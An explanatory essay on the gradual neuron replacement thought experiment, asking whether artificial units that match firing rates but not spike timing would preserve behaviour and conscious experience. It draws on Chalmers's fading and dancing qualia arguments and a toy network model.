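# Gradual neuron replacement with units that keep firing rates but not spike timing

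## Spikes, firing rates and the neuron replacement thought experiment

Gradual neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial units that do the same job, until no biological neurons remain, and philosophers ask what happens to the person's conscious experience along the way. In the usual version, each unit sends the same signals the neuron would have sent, at the same times. In a variant, each unit fires as often as the neuron would have fired for the same inputs, but at different times. This is a rate-matched unit, while one that also matched the neuron's timing to within a millisecond or so would be a timing-exact unit. The variant raises the questions of whether anyone, including the person, would notice the difference, and whether the answer would reveal anything about what consciousness depends on.

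### How a neuron fires

A neuron receives signals on its branching dendrites and sends signals out along a fibre called the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell has a voltage of about −65 millivolts (mV) relative to its surroundings. When a signal arrives at a synapse, the junction with another neuron, this voltage changes slightly and then returns to its resting level. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage towards a threshold, and inhibitory synapses lower it.

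In the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues put a single excitatory push at around 1 mV and the threshold at some 20 to 30 mV above rest, so about 20 to 50 pushes have to arrive before the earlier ones fade. If the voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse of about 100 mV that lasts one or two milliseconds. The spike travels down the axon and gives a small push to every neuron at the far end, often more than 10,000 of them in vertebrate cortex.

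As long as the inputs are few, the pushes simply add up:

u(t) = u_rest + Σ ε(t − t_f)

Here u(t) is the voltage at time t, u_rest is its resting value, t_f is the arrival time of an input spike, and ε is the small, temporary bump in voltage that each spike causes. The sum runs over all the spikes that have arrived. The formula contains arrival times but no firing rates, so a rate can affect the neuron only through the individual spikes that make it up. How much the exact timing of those spikes matters depends on how many inputs there are and how they relate to one another.

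The spikes of a given neuron all look alike, so they can carry information only through their number and timing.

### Rate, timing and the choice of window

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires in a given time window divided by the length of that window. Spike timing is when each spike occurs, relative to a stimulus, to the same neuron's other spikes or to the spikes of other neurons. Suppose one neuron fires every 100 milliseconds, at 50, 150 and so on up to 950 milliseconds, and a second fires at 12, 30, 41, 260, 275, 510, 790, 803, 815 and 960 milliseconds. Over the full second, both have a rate of 10 spikes per second, but their spike timing differs.

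With a window of 100 milliseconds, the metronomic neuron still has a rate of 10 spikes per second in every window. The irregular neuron's rate starts at 30, drops to 0, rises to 20 and then stays at 0 for two windows. A one-millisecond window has room for at most one spike, so the rate is always either 1,000 or 0, and the list of rates also gives the spike times. The phrase "same firing rate" therefore has a definite meaning only when the window is specified. A unit that has to match only the count per second can put its spikes almost anywhere within each second, while one that has to match the count in every millisecond is a timing-exact unit.

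Two or more neurons fire in synchrony when their spikes fall within a few milliseconds of one another more often than their rates alone predict. If two neurons fire irregularly and independently at 10 spikes per second, their spikes will land within 2 milliseconds of each other about 0.4 times per second by chance. If recordings show five such coincidences per second, the neurons are firing in synchrony, which can't be detected from either neuron's rate. Replacing both neurons with units that matched their rates but placed spikes independently of each other would reduce the coincidences to about 0.4 per second.

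Some of the confusion arises because neuroscientists also use "rate" for other averages. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, distinguishes an average over time, as above, from an average over many neurons in a short window and an average over many repetitions of the same stimulus. The average over repetitions gives a neuron's probability of firing from moment to moment. It can rise and fall within milliseconds, but it does not determine which neurons fired together on any one occasion. Only an experimenter can collect this average. *Variability of Spike Trains and Neural Codes*, a chapter of the textbook by Gerstner and colleagues, gives the example of a frog hunting a fly, which cannot wait for the fly to repeat its path until there is enough data for an average. An average over many similar neurons is more realistic, because a neuron with thousands of inputs can sum them all at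 once. But the surgeons in the thought experiment replace one neuron at a time, and each unit must match the spike count of the neuron it replaces, so the relevant rate is the average over time.

### The neural coding dispute

Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the timing of spikes matters to the brain or only their rate. One view is that the firing rate carries the information and the irregular timing of spikes is noise, which other neurons average away. This view goes back to Adrian and Zotterman's early recordings from sensory nerve fibres in frog muscle, where a stronger stimulus changed the frequency of the spikes. Many later results fit the same pattern. For instance, many cells in the primary visual cortex fire more when a bar at one particular angle moves across the animal's view.

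The other side holds that spike timing also carries some of the information, though its defenders accept that rates matter. According to Brette, the rate view is the claim that rates are enough to describe what neurons do, while the timing view is only the claim that they are not enough. He thinks the rate view has virtually no support. That judgment reflects his own commitment to the timing view, but he is right that the burden of proof falls on the rate view, because it is the stronger claim.

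The speed of some behavior is one reason to take spike timing seriously. According to *Variability of Spike Trains and Neural Codes*, a fly can change direction within 30 to 40 milliseconds of a new stimulus, by which time a neuron in the pathway has received perhaps one or two spikes. The chapter gives two other examples of timing that carries information. Touch receptors in the human fingertip fire their first spike sooner or later depending on the direction of the force, and this timing is consistent across repeated touches. In the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, background activity rises and falls rhythmically, and the point in that cycle at which a neuron fires gives information about the animal's location that the neuron's firing rate does not fully account for.

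Sceptics doubt that neurons can detect coincidences to within a millisecond, and that networks can reliably pass synchronous firing along. The review *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* describes both doubts, along with the most common objection, which is that neurons' responses vary. When an animal sees the same picture twice, a neuron in its cortex will usually fire a different number of spikes, and at different times, so sceptics ask how spike timing could carry a message.

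Brette replies that this rules out only theories in which spikes follow the stimulus at a fixed delay. Most timing theories concern when neurons spike relative to each other, and two neurons can keep the same relative timing even if their delay from the stimulus varies. He also points to experiments on neurons in slices of brain tissue, which reproduce their spikes to about a millisecond when the experimenter injects the same fluctuating current again. Much of the variability in a living brain therefore probably comes from the changing state of the surrounding network. The reply seems sound, but it only defends the timing view against this objection and isn't evidence that the view is correct.

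Brette makes another point about firing rates that matters more for the replacement case. A quantity can vary with the stimulus, and an experimenter can infer the stimulus from it, even if it plays no part in causing what happens next. Blood oxygen in the visual cortex, for example, changes with the angle of a bar, but nobody concludes that the cortex computes with blood oxygen. The same point applies to spike timing, and much of the evidence for timing codes consists of showing that an outside observer can extract information from spike times. A unit with the wrong timing will change what the brain does only if something downstream depends on the timing.

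The two positions also partly overlap. A neuron with a high firing rate tends to fire its first spike early, so information in the timing of that spike is partly information about the rate. The neuroscientists Theunissen and Miller proposed a stricter test, which counts a spike pattern as a temporal code only if it has finer temporal structure than the stimulus. Precisely timed spikes that merely follow a fast-changing stimulus do not qualify.

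### Why the answer may differ from place to place

Few neuroscientists now seem to expect one answer for the whole brain. In the retina and parts of the auditory brainstem, spikes recur at nearly the same times whenever a stimulus is repeated, but in the cortex they mostly do not. Theory gives some reason to expect such differences. In *How to Describe Neuronal Activity*, Gerstner and van Hemmen analysed a model network and found that mean rates describe it adequately only when the active neurons fire incoherently, without synchrony or other patterns across cells. *On the Contraction of Excitable Systems* (2025) links the reproducibility of spike times to a circuit's stability. Spike times are reproducible and can serve as signals if an input quickly wipes out differences in the circuit's starting state. If those differences persist, it is more natural to describe the circuit's activity in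 rates.

Recordings differ on how much spike timing adds to firing rate. Witham and Baker (2014), in *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion*, recorded from monkeys that held a finger in one of four positions against one of two opposing forces. In every area they tested, firing rate, irregularity of firing and the strength of any rhythm between 15 and 25 cycles per second all carried information about the task. But in 93% of neurons the rhythm was highly redundant with the rate, whereas irregularity and rhythm were most often independent of each other. Some aspects of timing therefore add little to a spike count. *Spatiotemporal Spike Coding of Behavioral Adaptation in the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that, in this frontal area, taking timing into account brought the largest gains for neurons whose spike counts differed little between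 stages of a task.

Samiei, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Bracket Coding*, describe a mixture of the two codes in mice. They trained a decoder, a program that guesses from the spikes which image a mouse is viewing, and pooled the spikes over longer and longer windows. Pooling reduced the errors up to a point, which suggests that within that stretch the spike count mattered rather than the timing. With longer windows, the errors rose again. These turning points came at consistent times after the image appeared, and the consistency largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the spike times. They found the pattern in the visual thalamus and visual cortex but not in the hippocampus, where its absence is weak evidence about timing because they did not expect to find this kind of visual information there at all. If the result holds up, a rate-matched unit in the visual cortex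 would do better with windows that end where these stretches end, because a window that crossed a boundary could have the right total and still mix two different messages.

### Functional organization and grain

The thought experiment is about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Many philosophers hold that qualia depend on a system's functional organization and not on its material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a functional organization by the number of parts, the possible states of each part, the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs, and the rules for outputs. Two systems with the same organization, in corresponding states, are functional isomorphs, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon.

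The list depends on the grain, meaning how finely one divides the system up. Chalmers notes that at a very coarse grain, a brain might have just two parts, the left and right hemispheres. At a finer grain, each neuron is a part, but one still has to decide what counts as its state. If the state is the number of spikes in the past second, the two neurons with ten spikes each end the second in the same state. If the state is whether the neuron is firing in this millisecond, they are in different states whenever either of them fires, since they have no spike times in common. A brain of rate-matched units might therefore be a functional isomorph of the original at the grain of one-second spike counts but not at the grain of single milliseconds.

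An organization at the grain of rates also needs rules that take input rates to output rates. Brette stresses that many different spike trains share one rate, so such rules exist only if the differences among those trains have no net effect on output rates. If they do have an effect, a unit could fire at exactly the right rate while the neurons it feeds fire too much or too little. The unit would then have a local match, because its own rate is correct, but not a network match, in which every neuron, replaced or not, fires at the rate it would have had without the replacement. Only a network match preserves the organization at the grain of rates.

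The grain, or level of detail about the neurons, that determines a person's behaviour may differ from the grain that determines their experience, though the two are easy to confuse. Behaviour here includes everything the person would do or say in any circumstances, including what they would say about their own experience. Precise timing in the circuits that control the hand might matter a great deal for picking up a cup but not at all for how the cup looks. Or firing rates over tens of milliseconds might determine everything a person says, while the look of red depends on synchrony. In that case, someone with rate-matched units could go on praising the red of a tomato that no longer looked red to them.

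Experimenters can directly investigate at least part of the question about behaviour by changing spike timing and watching what the animal or person does. Experience is harder to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) leaves open which electrical property of the brain best explains consciousness, with spike rate and synchrony among the candidates, and it gives priority to people's own reports as evidence. But reports are a form of behaviour, so if scrambled timing left behaviour exactly as it was, the person with the tomato would give the same report whether or not the red had faded. Only an argument could settle whether it had, and Chalmers attempts to supply one with his fading and dancing qualia arguments.

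## The fading and dancing qualia arguments and the grain they assume

The replacement scenario goes back at least to the dispute over the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a system could share the brain's organization and still lack consciousness, for example if it were built out of water pipes. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, and Savitt (1982) discussed versions of neuron replacement in the journal that had printed Searle's paper. Cuda (1985) then used the scenario to argue against people who, like Searle, believe that the mind is physical but deny that organization is enough for it. He imagined a large number of homunculi who know neurophysiology well, each with a tiny device that can read and change a neuron's state.

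Chalmers uses the scenario in two arguments for his principle of organizational invariance, according to which systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. He accepts that a silicon duplicate without experience is logically possible, but claims that the laws of nature in our world rule it out. He offers the arguments as reasons to find alternatives to the principle implausible, not as proofs.

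### Fading qualia

The first argument starts from the supposition that the principle is false and derives something hard to believe.

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organization as a conscious person but experiences nothing.
2. A series of systems connects the person to Robot. Each one has one more chip and one less neuron than the last, and all of them have the person's organization.
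3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either all at once or gradually.
4. It does not disappear all at once.
5. If it disappears gradually, some system on the way is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. Conscious, rational systems are not that wrong about their own experience.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

In defence of step 4, Chalmers points out that a sudden disappearance would let surgeons turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single neuron. They could repeat the procedure inside that neuron until swapping a few molecules was enough to switch the experience. No known fundamental law has a jump of this kind. Small causes have large effects in some physical systems, but the effect still passes through intermediate values, which leads back to gradual fading.

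Steps 5 and 6 concern Joe, Chalmers's name for a system about halfway along the series. At a basketball game, Joe sees tepid pink where the original person would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a distant rumble instead of the crowd's roar, and feels only a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But Joe has the same organization as the original person, so he praises the bright uniforms and complains about the noise and his head. If believing something is a matter of how one's brain functions, he also believes what he says.

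When people's experience fades in ordinary life, as when they grow drowsy, they function differently from someone who is wide awake and usually do not insist that they are wide awake. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers attributes this to impaired reasoning, and Joe's reasoning is unimpaired. Chalmers therefore thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded.

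The argument resembles the puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. Chalmers denies that he makes the same mistake, since he allows that consciousness could come in degrees and objects to the intermediate cases because of Joe's error. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 6, which is a generalization from people with ordinary brains.

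### Searle's scenario and the lack of room for new beliefs

Searle had described the halfway stage differently, with a patient who notices what is happening. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." His consciousness shrinks to nothing while his body goes on behaving normally. On this account there is no massive error, because the patient has true beliefs about his fading experience but can't act on them.

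Chalmers replies that there is no room in the system for these beliefs. Unless one holds a very strong form of dualism, a new belief has to show up as some difference in how the system functions, even if it never affects speech. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, when they supported thoughts like "nice basketball game". Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are having the new thoughts. So nothing physical would correspond to the patient's horror, unless the mere presence of silicon changed what the neurons' activity meant.

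This seems a good reply to Searle, but it depends on the remaining neurons doing exactly what they would have done without the surgery. If the chips made them fire differently, that physical change could correspond to a new belief. Searle also suggested that the implants might slowly paralyse the patient or impair him in some other way. Chalmers sets that aside as irrelevant because the principle applies only to systems that keep the original organization. A replacement that disrupts this organization is therefore not a counterexample to the principle, but the principle also gives no reason to think such a replacement would preserve experience.

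### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading qualia argument works, it shows only that Robot experiences something. Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The intermediate systems would then see colours in between, and they would not be badly wrong about anything, since any two shades they reported as different would look different to them.

To exclude this possibility, Chalmers again supposes that the principle is false, so that a person sees red and the silicon duplicate sees blue. He considers the stages at which surgeons have replaced 10%, 20% and so on of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so the experiences at two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Chalmers takes himself as one of these two systems and calls the other Bill. They differ physically only in one circuit, at most a tenth of the brain, which is neural in Chalmers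 and silicon in Bill. For simplicity, he supposes that Bill sees blue.

Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. Chalmers looks at a red apple while someone flips the switch. He is now physically like Bill, apart from a disconnected neural circuit, so the apple should look blue to him. Flipping the switch back and forth should make red and blue dance before his eyes. But the flip doesn't change his organization, so he doesn't flinch, hesitate or say that anything is strange. He would have to miss a large change in how the apple looks while looking straight at it, and Chalmers finds that even harder to believe than Joe's error.

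The switch can also be used to argue against the idea that silicon has no experience at all, because two neighbouring systems between vivid experience and none would differ enough in experience to notice. Chalmers adds that if experience depended on more than organization, our own qualia might be dancing all the time. The molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons keep doing the same job, and he sees no principled reason why a change to silicon would alter qualia if these changes did not.

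### Objections to the arguments

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) proposes an alternative to sudden disappearance and fading. If a man loses his hairs one at a time, at some stages he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Mogensen suggests that the same holds for having the vivid experience of the basketball game. The person at the start of the series definitely has it. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether the person has it, but they definitely have no other experience, such as a pale version of the game. At the end, they definitely have no experience. On this view, nobody in the series sees pink while claiming to see red, and no single neuron replacement takes anyone from definitely having an experience to definitely having none.

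The proposal suits people who think consciousness is a kind of brain activity. As chips replace the neurons, the overall pattern of activity stays the same, and it only becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some stage it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of somebody else.

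Some philosophers hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. On their view, one neuron would have to make the difference. In Mogensen's second analogy, someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades, but every legible copy still describes the socks as bright yellow. Experience might likewise keep its full content until the physical process that carries it fails.

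The indeterminacy proposal faces a problem if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. One would expect Joe to end up blind but otherwise fully conscious, while still insisting that he can see, which is the kind of error Mogensen wants to avoid. He therefore assumes that no part of the brain's activity is conscious on its own, only as part of a pattern across the whole. He admits this is controversial but notes that Chalmers accepts a related view with some caveats. People who reject the assumption often do so because they think activity in a small visual area can be conscious by itself. But such activity may not be available for the person to report, so their view also gives reason to doubt step 6.

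Chalmers could answer that Mogensen's borderline cases are unlike anything familiar. When people drift off to sleep, it may become unclear whether they are conscious, but their experience also becomes less rich. Joe would be on the border between experiencing a full-colour basketball game and experiencing nothing. Mogensen reasonably says that there are no undisputed borderline cases to generalize from, but this also means that no familiar case supports his description. He has shown that someone who already thinks consciousness needs biology can avoid attributing an error to Joe, but he hasn't given anyone else a reason to think consciousness needs biology. His proposal also does not cover chips that change the pattern of activity itself.

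In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) object to the second argument, saying that a change of experience is not the same as an experience of change. The switch produces two systems, which they call CarboBob (with the neural visual cortex) and SiliBob (with the silicon one). CarboBob sees a red apple, and after the flip SiliBob sees a blue one. It doesn't follow that either system experiences a switch from red to blue, any more than two people experience a change when a camera cuts from one to the other. They agree with Chalmers that it would be very implausible for Bob, the subject, to experience dancing colours and report nothing, but they deny that Chalmers has shown that anyone would experience them.

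They also argue that nobody would notice the change. To notice that the apple has changed colour, SiliBob has to remember how it looked a moment ago. On their account, people remember a colour by reactivating some of the machinery they used to see it. SiliBob's machinery is now silicon, so he remembers the apple as blue and notices no change. They add that SiliBob's physical state is the same as if he had always had the silicon cortex. In that case he would have noticed no change, so he should notice none now.

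Part of this objection assumes that the two systems may be two subjects, and Chalmers has an answer to that part. He limited the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because he thought replacing half might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. He added that colour experience may depend on a small part of the visual cortex, in which case the surgeons could replace much less. It would be strange if a new person came into being whenever someone changed a few per cent of a brain. But the point about memory applies even if Bob is one person throughout. Chalmers could reply that misremembering an experience a fraction of a second later is as implausible as not noticing a change. That seems weaker than his original claim, since people make mistakes about the past far more readily than about what is in front of them. The objection doesn't apply to Joe, who is wrong about what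 he is experiencing now. Chalmers called the switch the more convincing case in 1995, but Mogensen reports that he has since come to think the fading argument is stronger.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) criticize the reliance on introspection in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. The philosopher Susan Schneider had proposed testing whether chips can support consciousness by replacing parts of a person's brain one at a time and asking the person at each stage whether anything had gone missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that anyone who needs this test already doubts the word of a person with an all-silicon brain, and has much the same reason to doubt the word of a person whose brain is partly silicon.

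They illustrate this with a deliberately crude model in which the brain has an introspection module that queries other regions and infers from their responses what the person is experiencing. Suppose surgeons replace a region that normally hosts the experience of thirst with a chip that returns the same responses. The module will then report thirst whether or not the person still feels it. Joe could likewise be wrong about everything he experiences even though no part of him is malfunctioning. Mogensen describes a related objection from Ned Block, who thinks that Joe's introspection is plainly malfunctioning and that Chalmers begs the question if he calls Joe healthy merely because his organization is normal.

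Chalmers's best response is that if introspection can miss any change that leaves the signals unchanged, people have no guarantee against such changes in their own brains, whose molecules are always changing. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can reply that introspection evolved to work in brains made of cells and is not guaranteed to work in hybrids. Neither side can refute the other by experiment, because both predict that Joe will call the uniforms bright red. Anyone who denies the principle must still accept that introspection can fail in this way, but how implausible that seems depends largely on how far one already trusts introspection in an unfamiliar kind of brain.

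### The grain clause

The principle covers systems that share their organization "at a fine enough grain". Chalmers means a level "fine enough to determine the behavioral capacities and dispositions of a cognitive system". He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough in the brain, although a coarser one might also work. Mogensen points out that replacements larger than single neurons could therefore also preserve the organization in Chalmers's sense, if they preserved the same behavioural capacities.

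Chalmers therefore sets the minimum grain by behaviour, including reports of experience. This doesn't make him a behaviourist, because the principle applies only to systems with the same organization. A machine that looked up every response in a gigantic table might behave exactly like a person, but it would be organized differently. The criterion implies that once the organization is fine enough to determine behaviour, no finer detail affects experience. Chalmers doesn't argue for this separately, so his two arguments have to establish it by treating any finer detail as they treat the difference between carbon and silicon.

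The parts at "the neural level" are neurons, but the phrase doesn't specify what counts as a neuron's state or how long a time step is. Under the rules, each part's state depends on the "previous" states of all the parts, which could be their states a millisecond ago or a second ago. Mogensen requires functional isomorphs to be in corresponding states at corresponding times. This leaves the same gap, because times could correspond to the nearest millisecond or second.

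In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers limits the choice of grain with a rule that a physical system implements a computation if we can group its physical states into types that cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies. Under this rule, we can group all spike trains with the same rate into one type only if the differences between them have no net effect on output rates, which is the condition Brette pointed out. A philosopher who wants to ignore spike timing therefore has to show that the brain meets this condition.

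The clause does not specify a time resolution in milliseconds. If the neural level is fine enough, a grain that includes exact spike times certainly is too. Whether a coarser grain would also be enough depends on what people and animals can still do when spikes arrive at the wrong times.

### How exact a chip has to be

A second requirement applies to each chip individually. Chalmers's first chip performs "precisely the same local function as the neuron". Tiny transducers take in electrical signals and chemical ions, the chip computes on them, and other devices convert the result into electrical and chemical outputs. He says the replacement makes no difference to the organization as long as the chip has the right input-output function, but he never says how exact the timing of its outputs has to be.

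The omission matters once a second chip is installed next to the first. In Chalmers's scenario, surgeons remove the devices between the two chips and connect the chips with an ordinary digital link. A signal takes some time to cross a chemical synapse, while a digital link might pass it on almost at once. Engineers have to build the missing delay into the chips only if timing matters. Chips with and without the delay both fit the description "the right input-output function" unless that function specifies when each output must occur.

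Every step of the arguments depends on this function. In the fading argument, every system in the series has to keep the person's organization, so billions of slightly late chips have to be harmless together, not just individually. The reply to Searle requires the remaining neurons to do what they would have done anyway, so the chips have to send them signals close enough to the originals.

In the dancing argument, timing matters at the moment of the switch. Suppose the silicon circuit sends each spike five milliseconds later than the neural one. The neural circuit sends a spike at 100 milliseconds, someone flips the switch at 102, and the silicon circuit sends its version at 105. The next neuron receives the spike twice. If the silicon circuit ran five milliseconds early instead, it would send its version at 95, while it was still disconnected. A flip at 98 would cut off the neural circuit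 before it fired, and the next neuron would receive nothing. One extra or missing spike might well not affect anything the person says or does. But switching a tenth of the brain would duplicate or drop a great many spikes at once, and the argument requires that the person never be disposed to react to the flip.

Chalmers could say that the timing has to be exact enough to preserve behavioural dispositions. This is reasonable and fits the grain clause, but neuroscience would have to determine how exact that is. He also notes that if silicon couldn't perform a neuron's function at all, the principle would still hold, since there would be no silicon isomorphs for it to apply to.

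Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, cite Chalmers and ask at what point consciousness should disappear if "functionally equivalent" hardware gradually replaced a person's neurons. They predict that measurable markers of consciousness, such as the integration of information and the stability of a person's self-model, will show no sudden breaks as long as the new parts are "functionally and dynamically equivalent". The word "dynamically" suggests that they think the time course of activity matters. But they define neither phrase and specify no grain or timing tolerance, so two laboratories could build quite different chips and both claim to be testing the prediction.

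### The gaps that Chalmers concedes

Chalmers lists differences in speed among the cases that his arguments don't cover. If a silicon system ran much faster or slower than the brain, surgeons couldn't put one of its circuits into a head and expect everything to work normally. His remedy is to run the experiment on a version of the system slowed down or speeded up to match the brain. This leaves open only the possibility that a change of speed could itself invert someone's colour experience, which he considers arbitrary. This is the closest he comes to discussing the timing of signals, but a uniform change of speed preserves their order and relative timing. Rate-matched units would keep the firing rates but change the relative timing of spikes, which no uniform change of speed could restore.

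The dancing qualia argument also leaves open the possibility that experience depends on history. Two physically identical people might have different experiences because one grew up in the northern hemisphere and the other in the southern. The switch can't test this, since flipping it doesn't change anybody's past. Chalmers has in mind a past that affects experience without leaving any trace in the person's present physical state. This has little to do with spike timing. A neuron's response does depend on when its recent inputs arrived, but those inputs leave traces in its present voltage.

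He also admits that a person might not notice an inversion between two colours at the edge of attention. He finds it unattractive to suppose that organization determines what someone sees at the centre of attention while something else determines what they see at the edges. The colours would presumably have to flip back whenever the person attended to them. This gap in the argument isn't specific to spike timing, though it would also cover any effect of timing confined to unattended experience.

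The gap for very mild inversions bears more directly on spike timing. Between dark red and a slightly darker red there could be nine intermediate shades, each indistinguishable from its neighbours. If a person's colours differed from their duplicate's by no more than that, each tenth of the brain could contribute a shift too small to notice, and we would expect the person to report no change after any flip. Chalmers narrows the gap by suggesting that surgeons could replace the small area on which colour mostly depends in one go, so that the entire shift happened at a single flip. The person could then notice a difference that they would have missed over ten small steps, but not one too small to notice even in full. If moving spikes by a few milliseconds made red look different by less than the person could detect, flipping the switch would not reveal the difference.

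## What rate-matched units do to the neurons around them

Engineers building a rate-matched unit would need a rule for when it should fire. Neuroscientists already have several suitable rules, which they use to look for patterns in recordings. If spikes from different neurons seem to line up, researchers scramble the recorded spike times on a computer and see how often the same alignment occurs by chance. Scrambling a recording doesn't affect the animal, but a unit in someone's brain would send its scrambled spikes to thousands of other neurons.

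### Three kinds of rate-matched unit

A *Poisson unit* computes how fast the neuron would fire given its current inputs, then generates spikes at random at that rate. At 10 spikes per second, it fires in each millisecond with a probability of 1 in 100, regardless of when it last fired. The spike count is therefore right only on average. In any one second the standard deviation is √10, or about 3 spikes, so counts of 7 or 13 are common. Over 100 seconds, the count will usually be within a few per cent of 1,000. The unit follows changes in the neuron's rate as long as they are slower than the window over which it computes the rate. It does not preserve the intervals between spikes, so even if the neuron fired at perfectly regular intervals, the unit would produce many short intervals and a few very long ones.

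A *jittering unit* moves each spike by a small random amount. Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022) compared this method with five others in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*. They report that shifts of up to 25 milliseconds in either direction destroy millisecond-scale relationships between neurons but keep slower ones. The spike count changes only where a spike crosses the edge of the counting window. But jitter blurs fast changes in rate. When a simulated neuron jumped from 10 to 80 spikes per second, jitter turned the jump into a ramp that began 25 milliseconds early and ended 25 milliseconds late. Jitter also made regular neurons less regular. In the most regular one they simulated, the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes rose from 40% of the average interval to about 75%.

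A *shuffling unit* keeps the intervals between spikes but changes their order. *Inferring information flow in spike-train data sets using a trial-shuffle method* describes this procedure. After one shuffle, the ten spikes of the irregular neuron from the earlier example might come at 219, 231, 376, 394, 674, 685, 700, 935, 948 and 960 milliseconds. There are still ten spikes, but the first 100 milliseconds now contain none instead of three. Shuffling would barely affect the metronomic neuron, because nearly all its intervals are the same.

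| | Poisson unit | Jittering unit (up to 25 ms either way) | Shuffling unit (within each second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike count in one second | Right on average | Right, except at the edges | Right |
| Changes of rate within the second | Kept if slower than the window for estimating the rate | Kept if slower than a few tens of milliseconds | Lost |
| Intervals between spikes | Lost | Altered | Kept, in a new order |
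| Coincidences with other neurons within a few milliseconds | Chance level | About chance level | Usually chance level |

The last row assumes that each unit scrambles its spikes independently of the others.

The difference between a Poisson unit and a jittering unit shrinks as the window gets finer. *Incremental self-organization of spatio-temporal spike pattern detection* describes a way to turn a fixed spike pattern into a Poisson process. Each original spike is replaced by a narrow bell curve whose height sets the probability of firing at each moment. If the curves are only a millisecond or two wide, nearly all the new spikes fall close to the old times. But the number of new spikes is still random, and each original spike produces none about 37% of the time and sometimes two or more.

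In a living brain, unlike in a recording, a jittering unit can't move a spike earlier, because the inputs that cause the spike have not arrived yet, and a shuffling unit can't reorder a second's worth of intervals until the second is over. Engineers could get around this by delaying all of the unit's output, by 25 milliseconds for the jitter and by one second for the shuffle. A one-second delay would by itself ruin a game of tennis, so to isolate the effect of scrambling, we can assume for now that the delays do no harm.

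### A neuron with 100 inputs

Each of these units can fire at the right rate, which is a local match. Whether the network also matches depends on how the receiving neurons respond to the spikes. This is easy to calculate in a toy model.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and fires whenever 20 spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds. Each input fires 10 times per second, and at first they all fire together. Each time, 100 spikes arrive at once, so the neuron also fires 10 times per second.

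Surgeons then replace all 100 inputs with independent Poisson units that fire at the same rate. The neuron still receives 1,000 spikes per second, but they are now spread out, with an average of 5 in any 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires only when a spike arrives and exactly 19 others have arrived in the preceding 5 milliseconds. The probability of finding those 19 is

P(19) = e⁻⁵ × 5¹⁹ / 19! ≈ 0.00000106

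or about 1.06 in a million. Since 1,000 spikes arrive per second, the neuron fires about 0.00106 times per second, or once in 16 minutes. Every input has the right rate, but the output has fallen by a factor of more than 9,000.

The effect of gradual replacement is less obvious. If surgeons have scrambled k of the inputs, each volley contains 100 − k synchronous spikes, and the scrambled inputs contribute another 0.05k on average in the same 5 milliseconds. The total is

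100 − k + 0.05k

which reaches the threshold of 20 when k is about 84. With 50 inputs replaced, a volley still supplies more than 52 spikes. With 80 replaced, the 20 remaining neurons can trigger the output without any help. Beyond that point the neuron depends on stray spikes arriving at the right moment, and by 90 replacements the average is down to 14.5 and most volleys fail. Surgeons who checked the output rate after every operation would find nothing wrong for the first 80, and might reasonably conclude that timing didn't matter. Yet the 85th unit is no worse than the first.

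Jitter has a more graded effect. Suppose all 100 inputs are jittering units, and their spike times follow a bell curve centred on the time of the volley. If the standard deviation is 5 milliseconds, about 38 spikes fall in the central 5 milliseconds, and the neuron keeps firing. At 10 milliseconds, about 20 do, so whether the neuron fires in response to a given volley is a matter of chance. At 20 milliseconds, only about 10 do, and the neuron responds to few volleys.

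If the volleys come exactly 100 milliseconds apart, shuffling the intervals between them changes nothing because they are all equal, so the neuron keeps firing. If the volleys come at irregular times, each unit shuffles its intervals differently, and the units no longer fire together.

By contrast, a neuron that counts its inputs fires once for every 100 spikes, however long they take to arrive. It receives 1,000 spikes per second in every version of the example, so scrambling changes when it fires, but its rate stays at 10 times per second. Some behaviour may depend on this kind of addition, since there is evidence that mice can sum spikes regardless of their timing.

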